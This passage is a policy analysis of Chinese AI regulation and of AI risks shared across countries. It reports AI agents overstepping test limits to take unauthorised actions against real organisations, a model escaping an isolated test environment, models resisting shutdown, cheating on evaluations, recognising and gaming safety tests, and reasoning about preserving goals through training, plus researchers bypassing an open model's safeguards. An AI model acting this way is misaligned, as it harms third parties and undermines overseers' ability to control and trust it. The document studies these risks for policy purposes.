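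Local governments want to attract investment, create jobs and get credit from Beijing for doing so. Liuzhou gets a robot factory and Anhui gets start-ups, and either may call its programme "AI Plus" or "general AI", depending on which phrase is in favour. A city's AGI plan is therefore better evidence of what its officials think will attract money than of what Xi wants.

The line between the state and AI companies isn't firm, because the state owns part of the industry. State-linked organisations accounted for nearly a quarter of the 1,177 generative AI services registered with the national internet regulator by early 2026, according to the HBS AI Institute. The government has also invested in private companies through more than 2,000 funds. Beijing could probably stop DeepSeek from pursuing AGI. Its tolerance and its money are a form of support for that goal, even if AGI isn't in any national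 plan.

### Who gains from the story that China only deploys?

In Washington, the idea that China puts deployment first helps people who want to change American priorities. Rinehart uses it to argue that by focusing on AGI research and regulation, the United States could miss the immediate benefits of AI. Chipmakers could use it to argue that selling to China is less dangerous than it looks, and people who want to slow AI development could argue that the United States has time to wait. The opposite view helps people who want tighter chip controls or fewer rules for American laboratories, since both are easier to defend if China is also racing to build the most capable AI.

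Someone can believe China isn't racing and still reject some of these conclusions. Chan told Congress to keep the controls on the most advanced chips, though he wanted most of the effort to go into strengthening American AI.

Emphasizing deployment makes China look like a helpful supplier instead of a rival for supremacy. Xi has said that AI can be an "international public good" and has promised to help poorer countries use it. That message is more convincing if people associate China's AI with crop forecasts and hospital software. The emphasis on deployment also protects officials at home from accusations that they lost the AI race, because they never said China was competing in it.

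## What does China do about AI safety and security?

China regulates public AI services more tightly than most countries do, and its binding rules mainly cover the content those services produce. A company can't lawfully open a chatbot to the Chinese public until it has assessed the system and filed it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and data. Officials have also become much more explicit about the danger of AI escaping human control, but they have mostly issued advice about it rather than binding rules.

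### Which measures are binding?

In *AI Policy in China*, Ng describes Chinese policy as layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards. Ng works at Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that specialises in AI safety. The table sorts the main measures by these layers.

| Measure | Date | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended | In force January 2026 | Law |
| Rules on "deep synthesis", such as deepfakes | In force January 2023 | Binding regulation |
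| Interim measures on generative AI services | In force August 2023 | Binding regulation |
| Measures on labelling AI-generated content | In force September 2025 | Binding regulation |
| National standard on generative AI services | In force November 2025 | Voluntary in name |
| Guidelines on AI agents | Issued May 2026 | Guidance |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Issued September 2026 | Voluntary |

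Xinhua says the amended Cybersecurity Law brought AI into China's legal system for cybersecurity. The law covers AI only in general terms, and companies' detailed duties come from regulations that the CAC and other agencies issue.

The national standard, which contains the 90 percent test for 31 types of risk, is the hardest measure to classify as voluntary or binding. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it in April 2025 as GB/T 45654-2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, which companies may in principle ignore. In practice, the CAC expects an assessment of this kind when a company files a chatbot, so a company that ignored the standard would probably have its filing rejected.

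### How a company gets a chatbot approved

The main regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. Suppose a company in Chengdu has trained its own model and wants to offer a homework helper to anyone with a phone. It has to go through roughly five steps:

1. **Check the training data.** The company must use lawful sources and respect copyright and personal information. A technical document that the standards committee published in 2024, before the national standard, tells companies to reject any source in which more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or harmful.
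2. **Assess the service.** Testers put questions to the model and check the answers against the 31 risks. The 2024 document adds a test of refusals. The model should refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer.
3. **File with the CAC.** The company sends its assessment to the CAC's provincial office, with its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and its user agreement. Officials there can try out the model before they pass the file to the national office.
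4. **Label what the service produces.** Where the labelling rules require it, people must be able to see or hear that AI made the content. The company must also put a hidden label in the file's data, so that other platforms can recognise it.
5. **Keep watch after launch.** If the helper produces illegal content, the company must stop it, adjust or retrain the model to prevent a repeat, and report the matter to the regulator.

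A company that builds its AI assistant on a model someone else has already filed usually only has to register with the provincial office.

This filing, called *bei'an* (备案) in Chinese, works more like a licence than the notification its name suggests. Officials can ask for changes or decline to accept the filing, and the company can't lawfully launch without it.

The limit on refusals prevents developers from passing a content test by making the model refuse anything close to politics. The 2024 document lists China's political system, history and culture among the subjects on which a model should answer ordinary questions. The Chengdu helper therefore has to discuss Chinese history with a 14-year-old in terms the authorities accept, which takes more work than blocking keywords.

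The 2023 measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values". They ban content that incites people to overthrow the state or damages national unity, along with terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and harmful false information. The standard's 31 risks fall into five groups: violations of those values, discrimination, commercial offences, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for their intended use. CSET, which translated the 2024 draft of the standard, concluded that the drafters mainly wanted to stop AI from producing content the Communist Party objects to, ranging from bullying and copyright infringement to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power.

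None of the five groups is devoted to dangerous abilities, such as helping someone design a pathogen. The 2024 document did tell providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in malware and in biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test or pass mark for any of this.

The 2023 measures also don't apply to a company that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A bank can use an unfiled model for its own paperwork, and a laboratory can run its most capable system internally for months without filing it. This resembles the possible gap in the EU's AI Act. If a Chinese company's agents broke out of an internal evaluation and attacked another firm, as OpenAI's did in July, the CAC would have had no chance under the filing rules to examine the model beforehand. China's laws against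 hacking would still apply to the attack.

### Agents, and the missing AI law

In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents. The guidelines call for developers to get better at detecting improper behaviour by an agent, intervening, blocking it and recovering from the damage, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk, alongside familiar problems such as poisoned data and software flaws.

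Users are also supposed to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. This is easy when an agent proposes a train ticket and waits for approval, but much harder for a company with a thousand agents, because checking every decision uses up much of the time the agents were meant to save. AI Plus, with its targets for spreading agents, pushes companies away from such checks. Guidelines generally carry less force than regulations in China, so the effect of this one depends largely on whether the CAC later turns it into a filing requirement.

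China has been discussing a general AI law for years. The State Council listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then replaced it in the 2025 plan with a vaguer promise to work on AI legislation. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into a broader law, Reuters reports. The word "research" suggests that a finished bill is some way off. Meanwhile, agencies can write narrower rules much faster than a legislature could, but nobody has had to decide what overall duty of care should apply to advanced models in China.

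### The framework, from 2024 to 2026

China's most detailed official account of AI risk is the voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework. A national standards committee has published a new version every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance.

The committee has included loss of control since version 1.0, where it said it couldn't rule out that future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. In version 2.0 it added that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before doing these things, and it adopted a new principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website linked that principle to threats to human survival, according to The Straits Times. Version 2.0 also gave more space to knock-on effects such as lost jobs, as the law scholar Wen Yuheng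 explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

The committee released version 3.0 in Jinan on 14 September 2026. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity of SAC's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) divides the risks into three classes:

| Class | Source of the risk | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Weaknesses in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment | False outputs, bias, poisoned training data, theft of a model's parameters |
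| Application | Mistakes, misuse and attacks when people put AI to work | Hijacked agents, robots that injure someone, automated cyberattacks |
| Derivative | AI's wider effects on humanity | Disruption of society, the environment, culture and ethics; AI escaping human control |

The inherent class includes the committee's warning that "individual countries" use export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. Few foreign readers would look for this in a document with "AI Safety" in its English title, and by the definitions used here it is a security and trade problem. But it fits under *anquan*, so American chip controls appear in the same class as a chatbot's false answers.

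The committee criticises both closed and open releases of AI models. It says outsiders can't properly inspect a closed model's safeguards. With an open model, anyone can weaken or remove the safeguards, and the developer can't repair every copy. This criticism of open models applies directly to those from China's leading companies.

Version 3.0 gives much more attention to agents than earlier versions did. The committee says that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and it added an appendix on managing the risks of agents. It also cites industry reports of models behaving in ways their developers never intended, such as resisting being shut down, concealing what they could do when they recognised a test, and breaking out of a test environment into real systems. The passage names no company, but the last example closely resembles the OpenAI incident. The committee worries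 that such behaviour could defeat human intervention and make safety tests unreliable.

In the preface, the committee sees signs that AI is already learning to improve itself, with each improvement speeding up the next, and asks whether the technology's pace and direction might go beyond what humans can predict or control. It calls for vigilance but doesn't propose a limit. Some Chinese developers want self-improving AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea".

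The committee calls for active research into norms on catastrophic risk that everyone could agree on. It has not written such norms, and the sentence calling for this research does not specify which abilities should halt a release. In the same sentence, the committee calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务).

That wording is partly a stock phrase, because the Party has long called development its first priority in governing. The committee also says that development and *anquan* deserve equal weight, and that preventing risk is the starting point and the goal of its work. Officials could quote the paragraph to justify either delaying a dangerous model or launching it. But the drafters chose to put development first in a document about risk, when they didn't need to.

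Wen expects the framework to matter even though it is voluntary, because regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products. Its advice could also become compulsory. The same committee published the technical document and the national standard behind the filing process, so it could add the new material on agents to a later standard, and the CAC could then require it before a launch.

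### Chen Yixin's six risks

The day before the committee released version 3.0, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI in a journal affiliated with the CAC. Chen's ministry is China's civilian intelligence service, and it rarely explains its thinking on AI in such detail. The essay sets out six categories of risk, in this order:

- **Political security.** Hostile forces use deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict.
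- **Cyberattacks.** AI finds software flaws and builds attacks so quickly that hacking needs much less skill and money.
- **Leaks and spying.** Foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect data, and careless Chinese users put sensitive information into foreign AI products.
- **Technological monopoly.** Some countries use sanctions lists, export controls and closed systems to hold others back.
- **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms, biased data and automated decisions damage trust and make it unclear who is responsible, while the law lags behind.
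- **War.** AI is moving from a supporting role on the battlefield to a central one, for which Chen cites the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

Most of these categories involve a foreign or hostile actor. Only the fifth is mainly about harm that AI causes without an enemy's involvement, and none is about loss of control. In the cyberattack category, Chen names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as a danger to China's critical infrastructure. American officials have similar worries about Chinese models.

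Chen's essay is better evidence of the security services' priorities than of the whole government's, because an intelligence minister is likely to write mostly about enemies. Still, Chen doesn't treat security as a reason to hold AI back. He opens by quoting Xi Jinping's instruction to keep the initiative in both developing and governing AI. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Beijing was rejecting US calls for a slowdown at the same time.

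### Control against speed

Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American research group that studies technology and national competitiveness, argues in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) that China's main tension over AI is between control and speed, and takes Chen's essay as the clearest evidence. The Party wants AI to spread quickly throughout the economy, but fears that this will weaken its command over information, data and social order. In the United States, people argue instead about safety and speed, meaning how fast developers should improve their models when nobody can be sure what those models will do.

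Lee finds the two sides of this tension in the bureaucracy. The Ministry of State Security and the CAC favour control. The NDRC, which plans the economy, and MIIT, the industry ministry, favour speed, as do local officials who want AI projects to show for their term in office. Lee admits that the division is rough, since MIIT helped write the labelling rules and all these bodies answer to the same Party leadership.

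The binding rules fit well with the view that the authorities' first worry was losing control of public debate. The filing process covers political content thoroughly but barely covers dangerous abilities. That worry would also explain why the government can regulate heavily and promote AI at the same time. Rules on content hardly slow down a factory's inspection system, because it produces no political content.

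The main objection to Lee's argument is that Chinese leaders now talk about loss of control in the same sense as foreign safety researchers. Chinese leaders had promised for years to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", but Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged from the context that they meant national security and China's sovereignty over its technology. It found the first hint of a different meaning in September 2021, when an expert committee of the science ministry published ethical norms for AI. Under those norms, people should be able to halt an AI system at any time, and AI must always remain under human control.

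Xi Jinping used nearly the same words in a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, this was the first time Xi is known to have mentioned loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Xinhua reported that he also called for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The standards committee copied that list into version 3.0 two months later, and the October guidelines on new productive forces contain a similar one. Officials are now expected to act on a concern that a few scientists first raised.

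According to DigiChina's commentary, "controllable" in Xi's speech could refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology, and the speech doesn't make clear whether China's leaders worry about AI systems pursuing aims of their own. The best sign that they might is Xi's distinction between inherent and secondary risks, which may mean he was thinking of flaws in the models themselves. Lee asks more bluntly whose control "human control" refers to.

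A November 2026 article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, was much less ambiguous. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what humans expect and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs quotes Matt Sheehan's view that no Chinese outlet of such authority had used stronger language about existential risk. The article didn't call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change in policy.

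There is also evidence of concern in the industry. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a centre for international security at Tsinghua University, says a consensus on the importance of AI safety is emerging in China, and cites public remarks about AGI by Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu. But it is hard to tell how widely people in China share a view when the state limits what they can say. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes the quietness of that debate to "control, not consent". For the same reason, the lack of public alarm does not prove that nobody in China is worried.

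Other Chinese experts accept the risk but consider it remote. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that AGI could escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. The think tank also tested coding models and found that most had too few safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The low ranking now looks dated because agents that were far from AGI escaped a test in summer 2026.

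Confidence in the state's power may also make the risk seem smaller. Lily Kuo, a New York Times journalist, suggests in The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible. China could do this faster than most countries, but it would help much less if the AI had already copied itself to servers abroad, or if the model was open and thousands of people had downloaded it.

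Lee's reading still fits the rules that companies have to obey, but it fits less well with what leaders have said since July. The two concerns may converge, because a government with either one would find tools for monitoring and stopping AI agents useful.

### The people who work on frontier risk

A fairly small group of Chinese scientists and policy experts works on the most extreme AI risks. Its main representative abroad is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 alongside the Paris summit. Singer and colleagues describe Tsinghua University as the association's centre, noting that the two share a phone number and address. The association's experts include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, the former deputy foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council.

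The association brings together existing bodies, whereas Britain built a single institute. This saved the government from having to choose among them, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, but it also leaves the association short of resources and without a clear place in government. One member, an industry research centre under MIIT, has done little work on AI safety. Singer and colleagues think the centre may be there to speak for industrial development.

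Some members test AI models for problems ranging from answers that harm China's image to help with making dangerous chemicals, though outsiders can't always judge how good the tests are.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre and one of the members, has published the most detailed Chinese system for deciding when a model is too dangerous. It sets two thresholds for each kind of risk. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a restricted release. One that crosses a "red line" should not go into use, and its developers may have to stop working on it. The system is based on the idea that capability and safety should rise together, which the laboratory calls the AI-45° Law after the 45-degree line this would make on a graph of the two.

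The laboratory tried this method in July 2025 on leading models, testing for hacking, help with biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking. Most crossed the yellow line for manipulation because they were good at changing people's minds. The hacking result is now out of date, given what AI agents did a year later. The method would work just as well on newer models, but nothing requires companies to use it.

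Company pledges are voluntary too. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the initial signatories of the Seoul commitments. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed the December 2024 domestic pledge coordinated by the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses and be more open about their models. The pledge sets no thresholds and has no penalty for companies that break it.

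Lee accepts that the companies' safety work is real, but thinks more immediate problems tend to draw their attention away from catastrophic risk. A political mistake by a chatbot can endanger a Chinese developer's business within days, while a dangerous ability that nobody has yet misused does the business no harm. A manager with spare engineers therefore has good reason to assign them to content filters.

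### What is published, and who can stop a release?

The rules, the standards, the three frameworks and Shanghai AI Laboratory's thresholds are all public. The CAC publishes lists of the services that have completed their filing. It doesn't publish the assessments companies submit, or say which services it rejected or why, so an outsider can learn that a chatbot passed but not how close it came to failing.

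Companies reveal even less about extreme risks. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for these risks internally but does not publish the results. California's law would make that harder. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed the isolated test environment of Britain's AI Security Institute. China's filing tests focus on a model's answers and might not reveal this ability.

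Chinese standards allow developers to commission independent safety assessments, and the drafters expect evaluation bodies and security researchers to examine open models. Anthropic has suggested placing independent monitors inside AI companies, but the Chinese government has not proposed this.

The CAC has the clearest power to stop a release. It can refuse a filing, and under the 2023 measures regulators can suspend a service if its provider won't correct a violation or the violation is serious. Britain's institute has no such power, and the European Commission has not yet used its own. But the CAC's power covers only services offered to the public in mainland China. No published rule names an agency that must examine a frontier model for catastrophic risk before its developer finishes training it, uses it internally or posts its parameters online.

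The draft export controls of October 2026 would give the commerce ministry some power over transfers abroad, though open-source releases would get an automatic licence. Even without a specific rule, the Party leadership can summon a company's executives and tell them to wait, and few would refuse. To act in time, it would need someone to notice the danger and report it, and at present the people best placed to notice work for the company that wants to release the model.

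## Are the most serious AI risks the same in every country?

The most serious AI risks are mostly the same in every country. American and Chinese models have shown the same dangerous faults, and a cyberattack or an epidemic that begins in one country can reach most others. But some countries are much more exposed than others, and some of what a government calls AI risk threatens only that government.

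### Three meanings of "shared"

People call a risk shared for any of three reasons, each of which can be true without the others. The same fault may turn up in different countries' models, harm that starts in one country may be able to spread to another, or governments may agree that something is dangerous.

Chatbots in Canada and Vietnam could have the same fault, such as giving wrong advice about drug doses. Each would harm only its own users, and both health ministries might not notice the fault. Harm can also spread to a country whose own models don't have the fault, or that has no models. For example, a criminal could use a foreign model to shut down a hospital in Malta. Governments can also list the same danger because they copied one another, whether or not anyone has found it in a model.

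Countries have reason to compare test results when their AI models share a fault. If harm can spread across borders, they also have reason to care how another country regulates its developers, even if those developers' models are nothing like their own.

### The same faults in American and Chinese models

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was comparing seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Both of Sol's were in one run, so the other nine runs must have been among Mythos 5's 43.

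Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI thinks they did it because they kept looking for ways to finish a hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible within its limits, but agents also overstepped those limits when the instructions were correct. AISI warns that it saw a small number of events under unusual conditions, and that it can't be certain when the agents understood they were acting in the real world.

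Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot, also got past the limits of a test in August, when it escaped an isolated environment. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the American firm Frontier Security ran the test independently, in an environment that used free software from AISI. Kimi K3 did not try to break into other companies' websites afterwards.

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3's hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts. The simulated network had nobody defending it, so a real company would be harder to attack. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop any of these attempts. The testers had switched off the American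 models' safeguards, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3 was therefore less capable than the best American models, but its safeguards would have done less than theirs to stop someone who wanted help with an attack.

Models from both countries also break rules to get the right answer. AISI said in July that every model it tested had sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations, by doing something outside the task's scope or explicitly banned. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 percent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. The security company Irregular found similar behaviour in GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai). The model repeatedly output code it had memorised after Irregular told it not to, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*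 (2026). These were different tests, so they can't show which country's models cheat more.

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a safety test could pass and then act differently in real use, which would make the tests less reliable. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, put models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising such a test to doing so nearly as often as American ones.

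In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026), Højmark and Newman of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, report a related behavior. In transcripts from routine tests, GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its present actions might change future models through training. A model with bad goals could use such reasoning to preserve them by behaving well during training, then pursue them later. In the examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. OpenAI has described similar reasoning in one of its own internal models.

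The most likely explanation for these similarities is that developers in both countries use similar methods. They reward a model for completing tasks, so they may also reward it for finding a forbidden shortcut. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that GLM-5.3's reasoning grew out of reward-seeking during this kind of training. If so, a developer in any country could get the same result by training a capable model this way.

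### How harm crosses borders

Cyberattacks spread easily because people all over the world run the same software. Someone who finds a new flaw in Google's Chrome browser, for example, can use it against a bank in Nairobi as easily as against one in New York. One exercise in the joint test of Kimi K3 used 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome. The best models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could take over the target, while Kimi K3 managed none.

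Software fixes spread the same way, but they only protect those who install them. A hospital with two overworked technicians may run a vulnerable program for months after a large bank has fixed it. In the latest version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity of SAC warns that uneven progress in AI is upsetting the balance of online security between countries and organisations.

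In the AISI incident, an American model in a British test could also have harmed users anywhere if the project's human maintainer had not refused the malicious code.

Biological weapons are the other obvious way for harm to cross borders, because infectious diseases spread between countries. Bengio and colleagues reported that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners make such weapons. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and some laboratory skill. But a country with strict rules for its own models could still suffer an epidemic that someone started with help from a model developed elsewhere. A chemical attack mainly harms people nearby, although most governments list chemical and biological weapons together. A model's ability to help with a chemical attack may therefore be a flaw in every country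 where it is used, but the harm from each attack would stay mostly local.

### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models can spread a dangerous ability across borders before anyone uses it. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, it gave access only to selected defenders because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, was also strong at building such attacks.

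Zhipu knew the model was risky. In August it postponed releasing the weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It gave selected security partners access first. Fasano and colleagues later got past the safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated attempts, using simple methods that failed against Claude with its safeguards on.

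They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and has a commercial reason to make open models look dangerous. But CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking, and Irregular reported that the model refused none of 13 attack scenarios and completed three of them at least once. Better safeguards might not have helped for long, because users can alter an open model, as critics cited by Baptista and Chen point out.

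Anthropic's restrictions therefore gave defenders a head start of months, which they used to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. The lead may not be any longer next time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model, released in June, as equal in hacking ability to an Anthropic model from February.

There is also a good case for open weights. Zhipu argues that volunteer programmers and small security teams need these tools, and that a few companies shouldn't control them. Hugging Face's experience supports this. It turned to GLM-5.2 after the July break-in because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for the investigation, according to The Straits Times. It is hard to say whether attackers or defenders gain more. Defenders have to find a flaw, fix it and get everyone to install the fix, while attackers need only one flaw they can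 exploit. But defenders can inspect their software before releasing it, which attackers often can't.

American politicians worry about a different effect of open weights. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party jointly reported that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track. Companies use the models mainly because they are cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier in performance. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor, among the companies that had used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

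The committees compare these models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Removing it took years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a company can replace a model without replacing physical equipment, though it would have to test its product again. It can also run the model on its own servers, with no connection to the developer. The committees' stronger point is that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. If a coding model put a hidden weakness into an American company's product, foreign customers would get the weakness too.

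Removing Chinese models from American products would reduce dependence on China, but it wouldn't take GLM-5.3 away from a criminal who has already downloaded it. The committees also want the United States to build an alternative. If it had open weights and was just as capable, nobody could recall it either.

Dangerous abilities may also spread from the United States to China. The committees conclude that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Beijing calls American accusations of AI theft "groundless". If the committees are right, keeping a model's weights secret doesn't fully stop its abilities from spreading, because a competitor can learn from its answers.

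### What official risk lists have in common

Governments recognise many of the same dangers, at least on paper. The table compares China's framework with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Under the EU code, every developer of the most capable models must assess four specific risks and look for others. The European column shows only those four.

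| Risk | China's framework (2025 and 2026 versions) | EU code of practice | International AI Safety Report 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation of people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| False or unreliable answers | Yes | Not named | Yes |
| Job losses | Yes | Not named | Yes |
| Foreign governments cutting off chips and software | Yes | Not named | No |

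All three documents include the risks that could kill the most people, and their agreement extends beyond the headings. The Chinese committee warns that an agent with a legitimate task might break rules, form an intention to attack and carry out the attack by itself. AISI's incident in July closely matches that description.

A list doesn't show how much a government worries about each item, though. China's framework includes loss of control, but the framework is voluntary, and Chen Yixin's six categories omit that risk. The AI Action Plan, the main American document, also omits it, even though companies in the United States build the most capable models.

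### Risks that differ from country to country

Threats to the Communist Party's rule are the clearest example of a risk that other countries don't share. A developer can get into serious trouble in China if its chatbot criticises the Party, but the same criticism would be unremarkable in Canada. In democracies such as Kenya and France, a fake recording of a candidate released two days before a close election could change who governs. China doesn't face this risk because it has no competitive national elections.

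Most countries buy their advanced chips abroad, and the United States relies heavily on factories in Taiwan, but the danger of this dependence varies by country. A war in Taiwan would hurt almost every country, while an American export ban mainly hurts the countries it targets.

The risk of job losses depends on who does the work that AI can take over. Japan is short of workers, so its government has less to fear from automation than the government of China, where many graduates are unemployed. The Philippines has more to fear than either in one respect, because over a million people there work in call centres and similar services for foreign clients. If an American airline replaces its call centre in Manila with a chatbot, workers there lose their jobs and the Philippine government has no say in the decision.

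Countries that only import AI face other risks too, partly because they have few people who can test a frontier model and little power to make a developer fix one. A company in California or Hangzhou has little commercial reason to check its model's medical advice in Chichewa, a language of Malawi and Zambia. If a Zambian clinic uses the model through a website, the developer can change or withdraw it at any time. If the clinic downloads an open model, nobody can take it away, but the clinic has to find and install any fixes itself.

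Countries that import their AI models avoid one danger, since they have no laboratories from which an experimental model might escape. But they are as exposed as any other country to attacks by models from elsewhere. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (July 2026) noted that Washington and Beijing had spent a week arguing about whose models other countries should use, when the most important news was what a model had done.

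### Does putting deployment first lower the risk?

A country that concentrates on using AI might avoid the worst of these dangers. A program that controls a cement kiln can't help anyone design a virus, and chips that run such programs aren't available to train a more powerful model. The incidents of summer 2026 also support this view, since they happened while developers and evaluators were testing very capable models, and AISI found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

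The argument works only if deployment takes resources away from frontier development. In China, it hasn't taken away enough to keep dangerous abilities out of models. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 appeared after the government launched AI Plus, and Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws. The shortage of advanced chips has probably held Chinese developers back more than deployment policy has.

Widespread use of agents also creates risks. The Chinese committee points out that people now let agents use networks, run programs and handle files. If an agent isn't limited, isolated and monitored well enough, a mistake in its reasoning can turn directly into a real action. The committee also worries that one faulty robot in a warehouse or on a production line could set off failures in the machines connected to it.

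Even a rare fault will happen often if enough agents have it. Suppose an agent oversteps its limits once in every 100,000 tasks. A firm that gives its agents 100 tasks a day would see this about once every three years, and might reasonably decide not to worry. A country whose firms give agents 50 million tasks a day would have 500 cases a day. Most would be trivial, such as an agent reading a file it shouldn't have opened, but a few might be serious.

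Ordinary users are also less likely to notice such an incident. AISI discovered its own only on the fourth day of the activity, when its security team saw unusual data leaving a test system. A furniture maker with 30 employees has no such team. The lack of known cases outside tests is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Irregular advises organisations to check how reliably a model obeys restrictions before giving it more access, but a firm hurrying to meet an adoption target has a reason to skip that check.

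The two kinds of risk can also make each other worse. A hostile or runaway frontier model could do more damage in an economy where agents already handle payments and electricity, because it would have more systems to hijack. Wide deployment could also help defenders if some of those agents looked for intruders.

The kind of AI a country deploys probably matters more than the amount. The system in Tai'an that checks photographs of power lines for faults can miss a hazard, but it cannot message a stranger or change another company's code. Many agents can do both, and agents count towards AI Plus's 90 percent target.

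## If the risks are shared, why do governments not act together?

Governments have agreed on so little about AI partly because each can do better by ignoring a danger it knows it shares with the others. They also disagree about how large the danger is, and none has a good way to check what the others are doing.

### An invented example

Suppose two imaginary countries, Arvenia and Bostria, must each choose between pressing on with more powerful AI and holding back. A country that presses on gains 3 units but adds a 10 percent chance of a disaster in which each country would lose L units. If both press on, the chance is 20 percent.

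The table shows the results when L is 20, with Arvenia's first in each pair.

| | Bostria holds back | Bostria presses on |
|---|---|---|
| Arvenia holds back | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| Arvenia presses on | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

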